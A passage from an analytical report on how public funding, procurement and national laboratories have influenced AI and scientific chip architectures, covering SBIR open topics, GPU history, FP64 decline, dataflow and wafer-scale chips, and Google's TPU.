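| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

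Open awards improved all four measures of innovation, although they were a third the size of narrow awards, which improved none. The negative estimates for narrow awards are mostly too uncertain to show harm. Narrow awards seem to have increased only a company's chance of winning more SBIR awards, and the evidence for this is fairly weak in the main sample. Some companies survive on SBIR awards without ever selling a product, a form of lock-in that the Air Force wanted to avoid.

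Open topics attracted different companies, with more venture capital and fewer earlier defence contracts, which might explain the result. Howell and colleagues adjusted for company age, size and 25 classes of technology, but this made little difference. Among 507 companies that had previously applied to narrow topics, winning an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by 16 percentage points. They also used software to measure how much the proposals within each narrow topic differed, as a sign of how much freedom the topic allowed. The effect of winning on later patents was about 7 percentage points higher in topics that allowed more freedom. These tests make it likely that the freedom to propose ideas matters in itself.

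The estimates are still imprecise. The main sample had 328 narrow topics but only six open ones, and the 95% range for the advantage of open topics in later military contracts runs from about 1 to 39 percentage points. The data also track companies rather than technologies. Anduril, a weapons company, got its first government contract through an open topic in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023, but those contracts were not necessarily for the technology it originally proposed.

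Winning a narrow topic did not raise the chance of further military contracts either. This result matters because patents and venture capital might be unfair measures of narrow topics, where a product such as a special aircraft coating may have the military as its only customer.

The results are evidence against limiting an AI chip competition to one kind of design, such as an optical accelerator, but not against all government direction. An earlier study by Howell found strong benefits from SBIR awards at the US Department of Energy, where topics name a broad area such as solar hardware and software. A comparable chip topic might be cheaper inference on long conversations, with the architecture left to the applicants. Officials would still need a good way to judge the results, because performance tests can also be misleading, as Livermore's test of the STAR-100 was.

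The lesson is less certain to apply to larger projects. A company can write a $50,000 study on a product it already has, whereas a new accelerator may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to design. A government can fund a hundred varied proposals for such studies, but perhaps only one or two accelerator designs. The evidence for open competitions is therefore strongest for the early stage, before officials choose which designs to build at full scale.

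### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known advance market commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation contributed $1.5 billion. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years, and each qualified for $225 million from the fund. The companies first received $7 a dose, half of it from the fund, and later no more than $3.50. The Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a cheaper vaccine.

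A 2020 review by Kremer and colleagues reported that the fund had helped to vaccinate more than 150 million children. To judge whether the fund sped up supply, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such fund. Pneumococcal vaccination in the eligible countries caught up with the world average about five years faster. This suggests that the fund helped, but the comparison covers only two vaccines, which also differed in their manufacturing problems and in demand.

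The fund's effect on research is even harder to isolate. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and GSK and Pfizer were already far along in developing new ones when donors announced the fund in 2007. Both companies could expect large profits in rich countries, so they had good reason to finish without it. The fund more likely affected how much factory capacity they built for poor countries. An effect on research is more plausible for the Serum Institute's vaccine, but the Gates Foundation had also supported that vaccine's development directly.

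A commitment to buy AI chips could have the same limitation. If the winning company has nearly finished its design, the order may increase production without leading to a new architecture.

### How to measure the choice among designs

These studies mostly measure how much companies spend, where industries grow, and whether funded companies succeed, using existing records of budgets, jobs, patents and contracts. These records seldom include the designs a company considered and rejected, and patent categories are usually too broad to separate close rivals. A researcher could therefore find that a chip programme doubled private research and still not know whether it had moved anyone away from the GPU.

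A better study would begin before the government awards any money. Officials would list computing problems and randomly assign each one to either a narrow competition that names an architecture or an open competition that describes only the problem. Both types would have the same budget, deadline and reviewers, which was not true of the Air Force contracts. Reviewers would record the architecture of every proposal, including rejected ones, and draw lots between proposals with nearly equal scores.

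Researchers would then follow the designs for perhaps ten years. They would record whether buyers without public money paid full price for the chips, whether other companies adopted the same architecture, and whether programmers outside the project wrote software for it. They would also need to count all sales of each architecture, because a subsidised in-memory chip could succeed just by taking customers from another in-memory chip, without changing the industry's choice of architecture.

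The main obstacle to a statistical study is the number of designs it would need. Suppose 10% of unfunded designs reach private customers and funding raises this to 20%. A study would need about 200 funded and 200 unfunded designs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No government is likely to pay for 200 commercial accelerators, though several governments could pool results from small prototypes made on shared wafers. Researchers could use the prototypes to measure which architectures engineers explore, but would learn much less about which ones hyperscalers would buy.

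## American national laboratories and the graphics processor since 2000

Statistical studies can seldom follow one chip design from a research grant to the market, but the US government's dealings with GPU makers are easier to trace. Since 2000 the government has paid for university research that contributed to Nvidia's software, for development work at Nvidia and AMD, and for some of the largest GPU-based computers in the world. Its influence grew for about fifteen years, then shrank as AI companies began to spend far more.

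### From stream processing to CUDA

In the late 1990s DARPA funded research on stream processing led by the computer scientist William Dally at Stanford University. A stream program arranges its data in long lists, called streams, and applies small functions, called kernels, to every item. Results pass from one kernel to the next inside the chip, so the chip uses outside memory less. Dally's group built a processor called Imagine on this principle and designed a supercomputer called Merrimac, which was never built.

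Brook was a programming language for such machines. A Stanford team that included the doctoral student Ian Buck adapted it to ordinary graphics cards and published the results in 2004. Until then, a scientist who wanted to calculate on a GPU usually had to write the calculation as a drawing task. The program stored its numbers as the colours of an image, had the GPU draw a rectangle, and read the answers from the pixels. With Brook, the scientist wrote a kernel in a language similar to C, and the software handled the graphics commands. Some of the team's test programs ran up to seven times as fast as on a general-purpose processor. DARPA helped pay for the work, as did companies including Nvidia and its rival ATI.

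Buck joined Nvidia in 2004, and Nvidia introduced CUDA two years later. Like Brook, CUDA used kernels that run on many items at once, but it removed some of Brook's restrictions. A CUDA kernel could write to any location in memory, and groups of kernel copies could share data in fast memory on the chip. These features needed new hardware, which Nvidia paid for. The company said its first CUDA-capable GPU cost about $475 million to develop over four years, though much of that probably went to graphics. Nvidia also made CUDA work on its gaming cards, so a student could start with a card that cost a few hundred dollars.

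AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, released its own version of Brook, called Brook+. It was closer to Stanford's original language than CUDA was, but few programmers used it, and AMD dropped it within a few years. AMD and Nvidia could both use the publicly funded research, so it does not explain why CUDA won. Nvidia's long investment in hardware, tools and support is a better explanation.

Public money probably made GPU computing arrive sooner. It helped train people whom Nvidia later hired, including Buck, and Dally became the company's chief scientist in 2009. But other university groups were working on the same problem, and Nvidia would probably have opened its chips to programmers even without Brook.

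### Roadrunner and Titan

In 2008 Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos, became the first computer to pass a thousand trillion floating-point operations a second on the TOP500 test. Most of its speed came from a modified version of the Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The original Cell was fast at 32-bit arithmetic, but its main computing cores could do only about 15 billion 64-bit floating-point operations a second. IBM raised this to about 100 billion for Roadrunner.

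This is one of the clearest cases of a laboratory's needs changing a chip, but it had little effect on the market. Programmers had to divide each program among three kinds of processor core, and few other customers bought the modified chip. IBM abandoned the chip's planned successor in 2009.

Nvidia first added FP64 to its GPUs in 2008 and made it much faster in its next major design, Fermi. Fermi also had error-correcting memory, which repairs bits that flip by accident. Such an error can spread through a whole simulation, while in a game it might only produce a wrong pixel for one frame. When Nvidia unveiled Fermi in 2009, Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced plans for a supercomputer that would use it. The machine, Titan, arrived in 2012 with 18,688 GPUs from the generation after Fermi and became the fastest in the world.

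The timing suggests that Nvidia had Oak Ridge in mind, but oil companies, banks and universities wanted the same features, and supercomputers in China and Japan used Nvidia's GPUs before Titan did. Titan cost about $97 million, which would have been only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that year even if Nvidia had received all of it. Titan may have helped Nvidia more by showing that thousands of GPUs could run serious scientific programs, and by giving scientists a reason to rewrite their code for GPUs.

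AI researchers came to the GPU separately. The image-recognition network that drew wide attention to GPUs in 2012 was trained on two of Nvidia's gaming cards, so it needed neither Titan nor fast FP64.

### Development contracts for exascale computers

The Department of Energy's next goal was an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion operations a second. From 2012 the department paid companies for some of the research through programmes called FastForward, DesignForward and PathForward. *HPC Forecast* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2023) puts their combined cost at $400 million and describes the aims as lower power consumption, better resilience to faults, and better integration of networks and systems.

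Through PathForward, the largest of these programs, the Department of Energy awarded $258 million over three years to AMD, Cray, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), IBM, Intel and Nvidia in 2017. Each company had to pay at least 40% of the cost of its own project, which brought the total to at least $430 million. The department did not announce the size of each award, but an equal split would have given each company about $14 million a year. Nvidia was then spending about $1.8 billion a year on research and development and AMD about $1.2 billion, so this would have added about 1% to either budget.

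The funding may have mattered more to AMD, which lost money every year from 2012 to 2016. A company in that position might easily cancel research on a product with no early customer. However, the cost-sharing rule is weak evidence that the funding led to extra research, because a company could meet it with projects it had already planned.

The department also contributed to design costs when it bought the finished computers. Reed and colleagues estimate that this contribution was about $100 million per exascale system, in addition to the purchase price. The three machines used accelerators from two companies.

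| Computer | Laboratory | Entered the TOP500 at full or partial scale | Accelerator | Later history of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | 2022 | AMD MI250X | AMD developed it further |
| Aurora | Argonne | 2023 | Intel Ponte Vecchio | Intel began to withdraw it in 2024 |
| El Capitan | Livermore | 2024 | AMD MI300A | AMD sold a close relative for AI |

El Capitan is the best evidence that a laboratory order helped a chip reach private customers. Its MI300A accelerator combines general-purpose processors and a GPU in one package, with shared memory. AMD builds it from chiplets, which are small chips made separately and then joined. AMD replaced the three general-purpose chiplets with two more GPU chiplets to make the MI300X, which Microsoft and Meta bought for AI. AMD sold more than $5 billion of AI accelerators in 2024, while the whole of El Capitan cost about $600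 million.

AMD had other reasons to build such chips. It had sold processors with built-in GPUs since 2011, and the AI boom would have attracted it even without Livermore. The laboratories probably helped AMD enter the market sooner and with a more mature product. But the MI300X is a GPU, so the order strengthened a second supplier of the dominant architecture rather than an alternative to it.

Aurora shows that a large order can achieve little when other customers do not buy. Intel had PathForward money and a guaranteed buyer for tens of thousands of accelerators, but it could not turn Ponte Vecchio into a successful commercial line.

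### Features that can be traced to the laboratories

A laboratory can influence a chip by paying for research, stating requirements, or being a customer the designers hope to win, so the evidence of influence is stronger for some of the features below than for others.

| Feature | Evidence of laboratory influence | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faster FP64 in the Cell processor | Strong, because IBM made the change for Roadrunner | Almost none |
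| Error-correcting memory in Nvidia GPUs | Moderate, because many scientific and business customers also wanted it | Standard in data centres |
| NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between processors | Uncertain, because Nvidia announced it eight months before the department chose two supercomputers that used it | Important for training large models |
| Shared memory for the GPU and general-purpose cores in the MI300A | Moderate, because El Capitan was the main early order | Limited, since the MI300X leaves out those cores |
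| Liquid cooling | Moderate, because Sandia National Laboratories urged suppliers to develop it | Common |

According to the Reuters reporter Nellis, Sandia, the third of the nuclear weapons laboratories, began urging Intel, AMD and Nvidia to work on liquid cooling more than a decade ago, when it was still an exotic idea for chips. Some supercomputers had used liquid cooling long before that. Sandia may have given the companies a head start, but the heat from modern AI accelerators, which can each give off a kilowatt or more, would have pushed them towards liquid cooling anyway.

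Most of the features that spread were useful to AI customers too. Fast FP64 was not, and chip companies have begun to cut it.

### The decline of 64-bit arithmetic

*Ride the Wave, Build the Future* (Dongarra, Reed and Gannon, 2026) compares three generations of Nvidia's main data-centre GPU. The speeds below are in teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations a second). Tensor cores are Nvidia's matrix-multiplication units, and FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point format. The ratio is calculated from the two tensor-core rows.

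| | H200 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year given for the generation | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| FP64, ordinary units | 33.5 | 40 | 33 |
| FP64, tensor cores | 67 | 40 | 33 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 989 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| Ratio of FP16 to FP64 on tensor cores | 15 | 56 | 121 |
| Memory speed, trillion bytes a second | 4.8 | 8 | 22 |

Tensor-core FP64 speed fell by half while FP16 speed rose fourfold. The FP64 speed of the ordinary units barely changed, so programs that never used the tensor cores lost little.

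These generations leave out Blackwell Ultra, a 2025 version of the B200 in which Nvidia cut FP64 performance to little more than 1 teraflop. Rubin is faster than that chip at FP64, which may be why *Blackwell-Hardware in der Auslieferung* (Schilling, 2026) reported that FP64 performance had risen again. AMD has made a similar trade. Its MI300X could multiply FP64 matrices at 163 teraflops, while the MI355X, its successor for AI, reaches 79.

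How much Rubin's slower 64-bit hardware harms science depends on the program. A simulation that adds two long lists of 64-bit numbers, item by item, must read 16 bytes and write 8 for each addition. An H200 can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, enough for about 0.2 trillion additions, while Rubin can complete about 0.9 trillion additions a second. Both rates are far below the chips' arithmetic limits, so memory speed sets the limit and Rubin runs this program more than four times as fast. But if the program multiplies large 64-bit matrices, arithmetic sets the limit and Rubin's hardware is only half as fast as the H200's.

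Many simulations move a lot of data for each calculation and are closer to the first example. This partly supports Nvidia's position. Daniel Ernst, who directs its supercomputing products, told Nellis that the company remains committed to science and wants a balanced chip that can run real scientific applications alongside AI. Staff at Sandia are less confident. Steve Monk, who manages its high-performance computing team, described pressure from both the direction of chip design and supply shortages.

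### Can science still steer the market?

Dongarra and colleagues argue that scientific laboratories can no longer influence computing, at least through ordinary purchases. Laboratories used to do so by specifying and buying the earliest and largest examples of new technology. AI data centres are now far larger than any machine on the TOP500 list, so suppliers design for AI customers first. When microprocessors displaced custom supercomputers in the 1990s, the laboratories could at least buy the same microprocessors as everyone else. Now hyperscalers build some of the most advanced hardware for themselves and do not sell it.

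Differences in spending explain much of the change. In their 2023 article, the same three researchers gave the example of a laboratory that buys a $500 million supercomputer every five years. That averages $100 million a year, which is tiny compared with hyperscalers' spending. Reed, in *HPC In An AI World*, calls the scientific community "an accidental passenger" in the market for high-end chips.

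The laboratories' organisation adds to the problem. Co-design needs steady funding and a willingness to make large, risky investments, but most scientific teams rely on short-term grants from several sources and cannot risk rewriting a whole program for an experimental chip. Reed notes that Google built seven generations of its TPU during the exascale project. Each generation gave Google's engineers another chance to learn from users, whereas a laboratory may wait five years for its next machine.

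Dongarra and colleagues also doubt that laboratories can steer suppliers with performance tests, which they say mostly reflect machines that companies are already building. Livermore's tests did influence manufacturers in the 1970s and 1980s, but the laboratories were then a much larger part of the supercomputer market.

To address this, they propose building prototypes large enough for scientists to test with real programs, and accepting that some will fail. Each would cost tens of millions of dollars and might add a custom chiplet to hardware that companies already make. They also propose a national programme to obtain the same scientific results with about a hundredth of the energy. It would focus on moving less data, using high precision only where necessary, and designing algorithms and chips together. The result would be many small, efficient machines at research institutions instead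 of one enormous computer.

The chiplet proposal is the more practical of the two, because a laboratory could pay for one specialised part and share the rest of the design cost with commercial customers. But tens of millions of dollars would pay only for a prototype, and a company would need much more to turn it into a product. Dongarra and colleagues do not show that private customers would want that product. The hundredfold energy target is a challenge to researchers, and no design yet would meet it.

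### Emulated FP64 and chips for science

Nvidia's main technical answer is to emulate FP64 with faster, less precise arithmetic. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, splits each number into short slices, multiplies the slices separately and adds the results. Long multiplication works in a similar way. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, one can split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. Multiplying each part of the first by each part of the second gives 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting 672 left by four places and the next two products by two places, then adding all four, gives the exact answer, 7,006,652.

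An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so the software needs eight slices per number if each slice holds 7 bits. It can skip the products that are too small to affect the result, which leaves about 36 small multiplications for each FP64 multiplication. Dongarra and colleagues list the B200 at 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, enough for at most 125 teraflops of emulated FP64. That is three times the chip's native FP64 speed, not counting the time needed to split the numbers and add the products. They list Rubin at only 250 trillion such operations a second, so emulation on that chip has to use other low-precision formats. Nvidia lists Rubin's emulated FP64 speed as 200 teraflops for matrix multiplication.

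Emulation works well when a program spends most of its time multiplying matrices. It helps less with other calculations, and a matrix containing numbers of very different sizes may need more slices to stay accurate. AMD says the method suits fewer than 10% of scientific workloads and triples memory use, as Kampman (2026) reports in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC with its MI430X*. AMD is selling native FP64 hardware as the alternative, so its percentage needs independent testing.

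AMD's alternative is the MI430X, a GPU for national laboratories, government computing programmes and large research centres. *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026) gives its native FP64 speed as 288 teraflops, almost nine times Rubin's. AMD projects that it will be about four to five and a half times as fast as the MI300A on four scientific tests, but bases these projections on engineering models and early targets for the chip. *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built* (Amir, 2026) reports that the chip will not go on sale until 2027.

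The MI430X's memory speed is 23.3 trillion bytes a second, only slightly above Rubin's 22 trillion. The list-adding program in the earlier example would therefore run at nearly the same speed on both chips, and the MI430X would be noticeably faster only when FP64 arithmetic was the limit. The MI430X also has much lower AI performance than the MI455X, AMD's main AI chip of the same generation. Its peak speed with 4-bit numbers is 9,200 teraflops, less than a quarter of the MI455X's.

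This is good evidence against the strongest version of Dongarra and colleagues' argument. Public customers can still get a chip that suits them when a company can adapt an AI design at a modest extra cost. It is much weaker evidence that public customers can influence AI. Because AMD makes a separate scientific chip, it can still cut FP64 in the chips it sells to AI companies, as economic theory would predict when two products are poor substitutes. By June 2026 AMD was level with Nvidia in scientific supercomputing, according to *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026), although in late 2025 it had shipped less than a tenth as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

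Nvidia announced its own scientific chip, Rubin HPC, in November 2026 and plans to ship it in 2028. The chip will have more than 50,000 of the general-purpose cores that Nvidia calls CUDA cores, compared with about 28,000 in Rubin. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a feature that speeds up work on data with many zeros, which is common in biology and astrophysics. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026), Nvidia has not said whether the chip will have more native FP64.

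Nvidia gives a commercial reason, though competition from AMD and complaints from laboratories may also have encouraged the company. It expects AI agents to propose many new materials, molecules and engineering designs, all of which will need to be tested by simulation. Ian Buck, the former Brook researcher who now runs this part of Nvidia's business, made that case at the launch. If he is right, AI companies will become large customers for scientific chips, and the laboratories will benefit from the companies' demand.

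### Sandia's test of a dataflow chip

Sandia is also testing an architecture that differs from the GPU. Its Vanguard programme buys prototype computers to see whether a new technology could work in the weapons laboratories' main machines. The first, Astra, used Arm processors, a type more common in phones, and in 2018 it was the fastest Arm-based supercomputer. Sandia National Laboratories' *Not the largest supercomputer, but maybe the most interesting* credits Astra with preparing the way for Venado, a larger and partly Arm-based machine that Los Alamos installed in 2024. By then Amazon and Apple were also making Arm processors in large numbers, so laboratories had other reasons besides Astra to trust the technology.

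The second Vanguard machine, Spectra, has 128 Maverick-2 accelerators from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. The Maverick-2 is a dataflow chip that supports FP64. Its compiler turns an existing program into a graph of operations, and the chip rearranges itself while the program runs to suit the parts that matter most. This could save the months or years that scientists normally spend adapting programs to new hardware. NextSilicon's chief executive says the chip can deliver up to ten times the performance at half the power without any rewriting of programs, one of the claims Sandia is checking.

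In May 2026 Sandia and its partners announced that Spectra had passed a set of general supercomputing tests. Sandia had already named three programs that ran on the machine from the first day.

| Program | What it does |
|---|---|
| HPCG | Solves a large set of equations in a way that depends heavily on memory speed |
| LAMMPS | Simulates the movement of atoms and molecules |
| SPARTA | Uses random sampling to simulate low-density gases |

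These tests are a better selection than the single sample from which Livermore misjudged the STAR-100, because SPARTA takes different branches for different particles. But general tests still differ from secret weapons programs. A decision was due in autumn 2026 on whether to try problems that closely resemble the laboratories' nuclear work.

ServerNews' *LANL испытает ускорители Maverick-2* (17 November 2026) reports a second trial but no decision on Spectra. Los Alamos has installed four Maverick-2 chips to find faults, adapt its programs and advise NextSilicon on the design of later chips. According to NextSilicon, one chip reaches 600 billion operations a second on HPCG, about the same as a current GPU, while using half the energy. The energy saving is useful, but the speed is far short of a tenfold gain.

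Spectra is close to what Dongarra and colleagues recommend, because scientists can run real programs on a new architecture and the project is allowed to fail. It also costs far less than an exascale computer. If each accelerator cost $30,000, all 128 would cost less than $4 million, far too little to pay for the design of a modern chip. NextSilicon has relied on private investors to fund its design work. Sandia mainly offers the company expert testing and a reputation that might attract other customers.

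Sandia wants to protect its own supply of chips. James Laros, who leads the project, told Nellis that the laboratory has to keep its options open because "the mission is not optional". The laboratory has also installed wafer-scale machines from Cerebras, as Nenni notes in *As chip industry chases AI, U.S. national labs look to newcomers*. A large order for NextSilicon's Maverick-2 chips would help preserve an alternative for simulation, but it would have little direct effect on AI unless the company also persuaded others to run AI models on the chips.

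### Lux, Discovery and the Genesis Mission

The biggest recent public deals mostly buy hardware from AMD and Nvidia. In October 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) introduced Lux and Discovery, both for Oak Ridge. Together they involve more than $1 billion of public and private investment, with no published breakdown of the public and private shares.

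| Deal | What it provides | Accelerator | Influence on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | An AI computer, built quickly with private co-investment | AMD MI355X | None evident, since AMD already sold the chip for AI |
| Discovery | A supercomputer for delivery in 2028 | AMD MI430X | Possible, since the order came before the chip was ready |
| Mission and Vision | Two supercomputers for Los Alamos | Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform | Unclear, though the department calls the machines co-designed |
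| Genesis Mission | AI research projects and access to computing | None specified | None evident |

Lux is a new kind of arrangement for the department, in which public and private partners both invest and share the computing power. The department wanted to cut the time needed to install a supercomputer from years to months, which made a finished commercial chip the obvious choice. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux entered the list at number 14 in November 2026.

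Discovery went through an ordinary competitive procurement and is more likely to affect chip design. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems* describes a machine that will combine simulation with AI and outperform Frontier in every part of the system. The order gave AMD a committed customer for the MI430X about two years before the chip could go on sale, much as an advance market commitment would. It is unclear from the order whether AMD changed the design to win it or had already decided that scientific customers in several countries would justify a separate chip.

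Los Alamos, by contrast, chose Nvidia despite the decline in native FP64. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) names HPE as the builder of Mission and Vision and Nvidia as the supplier of the main chips. Co-design here may refer to the whole system, including its network, cooling and software. Los Alamos is evidently willing to buy an accelerator that Nvidia designed mainly for AI, which weakens any threat to switch suppliers.

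President Trump began the Genesis Mission, a much broader effort to use AI in science, by executive order in November 2025. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a first group of 278 projects. The government has set challenges in areas such as chronic disease, the power grid and weapons design, and has offered researchers public data to work on them. Microsoft has added $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services. Researchers who use that credit will add to demand for the chips Microsoft has already chosen.

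The programme may well affect which AI abilities advance, since it pays people to work on particular scientific problems. It can do this without a new architecture, and its challenges do not require one. If the government set aside 5% of the $5 billion for experimental hardware, that would provide $250 million, nearly as much as it spent on PathForward and enough for several of the large prototypes that Dongarra and colleagues propose.

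## Alternatives to the GPU that grew on private money

Google, Amazon and several start-ups have developed alternative accelerators mainly with their own or their investors' money. These chips are a rough guide to what companies would have built without public programmes. The more the industry diversifies on its own, the less of the change is due to those programmes.

### Why Google built the TPU

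*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google considered special chips for its data centres from 2006, but decided against them because the few suitable programs could run on spare computers at almost no cost. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognise speech would force it to double its data centres. It started an urgent project to build an inference chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought ordinary GPUs for training. The new chip was running in its data centres 15 months later.

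Google was the designer, the buyer and the user, so it avoided the hold-up problem and already knew roughly what it would save.

Google also knew exactly which programs the chip had to run. Most chip designers were then trying to speed up convolutional networks, which mainly process images, but these networks made up only 5% of Google's workload. Control Data did not know this much when it designed the STAR-100 for Livermore, whose programs were secret.

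Moving the programs was cheap too. Six neural networks accounted for 95% of Google's inference demand, and they totaled about 5,600 lines of code in TensorFlow, Google's AI library. The same code could run on a GPU or a TPU. Even if Google had rewritten all of it at the $11 a line that Thompson and Spanuth assume, it would have spent about $62,000. The larger software cost was the compiler and drivers, which Google paid for once.

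### How the systolic array works

The main part of the first TPU is a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. Reusing each number saves energy, because reading it from a large memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic does.

A two-by-two grid of cells works the same way. Suppose the top row holds the weights 2 and 5, and the bottom row holds 1 and 6. The input 3 enters the top row from the left, and the input 4 enters the bottom row one clock cycle later. Inputs move right and running totals move down.

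| Clock cycle | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | The top-left cell computes 3 × 2 = 6. |
| 2 | The 6 moves down and the 3 moves right. The bottom-left cell computes 4 × 1 + 6 = 10, the first result. The top-right cell computes 3 × 5 = 15. |
| 3 | The 15 moves down and the 4 moves right. The bottom-right cell computes 4 × 6 + 15 = 39, the second result. |

The chip reads each input once and uses it twice, or 256 times in the full grid. More inputs follow immediately, so after a short start-up period every cell works on every cycle. At 700 million cycles a second, the 65,536 cells perform about 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and addition separately.

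Jouppi and colleagues found the TPU 15 to 30 times as fast at inference as the Nvidia K80, a GPU that Google used at the time. That gap is a poor guide to how the TPU compares with later GPUs, because Nvidia had not yet added its own matrix units. Memory speed limited the TPU's performance on four of the six networks tested.

### From internal chip to product

Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018 but for years kept the hardware in its own buildings. In July 2026 it was starting to sell the chips themselves, according to Ghoshal's *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta has installed some. You estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Google's cloud chief, Thomas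 Kurian, told investors in September that its TPU business was twice the size of its nearest hyperscaler rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

Several deals became public in October 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs and an agreement under which Oracle will offer them in its cloud from 2027. He also puts Anthropic's TPU commitments at roughly $400 billion, though only about $161 billion of that is specifically for leasing TPU systems. Another $115 billion is for Google's cloud, with no breakdown by type of chip, and the rest is Anthropic's estimate of what it might spend from 2028 to 2031.

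Even the $161 billion is several hundred times what the Department of Energy spent on its exascale development contracts. Google also updates its chips often. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports four new TPU systems in one year.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon entered chip design by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company, in 2015. Annapurna's engineers first made chips to handle networking and storage in Amazon's servers. They later designed Inferentia, an inference chip announced in 2018, and Trainium, announced in 2020.

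Amazon could install these chips in its own data centres, but it had less secure demand for them than Google had for the TPU. Google ran its own search and translation services on the TPU, whereas much of Amazon's computing capacity goes to cloud customers who can rent a GPU instead. Amazon found a large user by investing $8 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Trainium. This resembled a government subsidy for a chip's first users, except that Amazon also gained a share of the user's profits. By November 2026, Amazon and Google were expanding the supply of their chips, according to クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026).

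Neither company needed a government to create its market, but few others could copy them because the method depends on already owning enormous data centres.

### Cerebras and the wafer-scale chip

A start-up has no internal demand for its chips, so it has to persuade others to buy them. Cerebras, founded in 2016, also chose a design that earlier companies had failed to commercialise.

A wafer normally has gaps between its chips, where a machine cuts them apart. According to its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras instead runs wires across these gaps to make one processor of 46,225 square millimetres with 900,000 cores. The largest chips before it measured about 840 square millimetres. To cope with defects, Cerebras includes spare cores and connections, and the system shuts down faulty parts and routes data around them.

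The third version of the wafer holds 44 billion bytes of memory beside its cores and can read 21,000 trillion bytes a second, which is 2,625 times the memory speed of Nvidia's B200. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 billion bytes at two bytes per parameter. A B200 has to read all of them for every token it writes for a single user, which takes 17.5 milliseconds. At the wafer's memory speed the same reading would take about 7 microseconds, though it would take four wafers to hold the model.

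The measured advantage is far smaller than 2,625 times. In the company's own tests with a model of that size, Cerebras produced 2,457 tokens a second, about 15 times the 164 produced by the fastest of four large cloud services. The difference is probably smaller because other steps limit the speed and because cloud services divide a model among several chips. The tests did not measure the cost of each token. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* says the design makes the system simpler but the chip more complicated.

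### Did the laboratories launch Cerebras?

Sacra's *cerebras systems* lists the Argonne, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories among the company's first customers. The order of the main sales helps show how much these laboratories could have mattered.

| Date | Customer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Argonne and Livermore | Early single systems |
| July 2023 | G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company | The first of several planned supercomputers, worth about $100 million |
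| October 2024 | Sandia | Kingfisher, with four systems installed of eight planned |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | 750 megawatts of inference capacity, worth more than $20 billion |
| March 2026 | Amazon | A preliminary agreement to install systems in its data centres |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | An agreement with few published terms |

Argonne and Livermore came before the large commercial customers, but investors had already paid for the design, so the laboratories cannot have brought the chip into existence. Kingfisher came more than a year after the first G42 order. The National Nuclear Security Administration paid for it so that the weapons laboratories could train AI models on secret data, according to Sandia's announcement, which Nenni reproduces. Sandia also led a study of whether future versions of the chip could combine AI with simulation, which gave it a chance to influence the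 design. If each system cost $3 million, all eight would cost $24 million, or about 5% of the company's 2025 revenue.

Cerebras's founders credit the laboratories only briefly. In their prospectus letter, they recall "a few visionary customers in supercompute and life sciences" but add that the early machines struggled to find a market. They say this changed because of ChatGPT and the later demand for fast inference. OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure likewise gives low latency as the reason for choosing Cerebras. This is only moderate evidence that the laboratories mattered little, because a prospectus is written to impress investors, and famous AI companies impress them more than a test machine in New Mexico does. The laboratories may still have helped Cerebras find faults and survive its early years.

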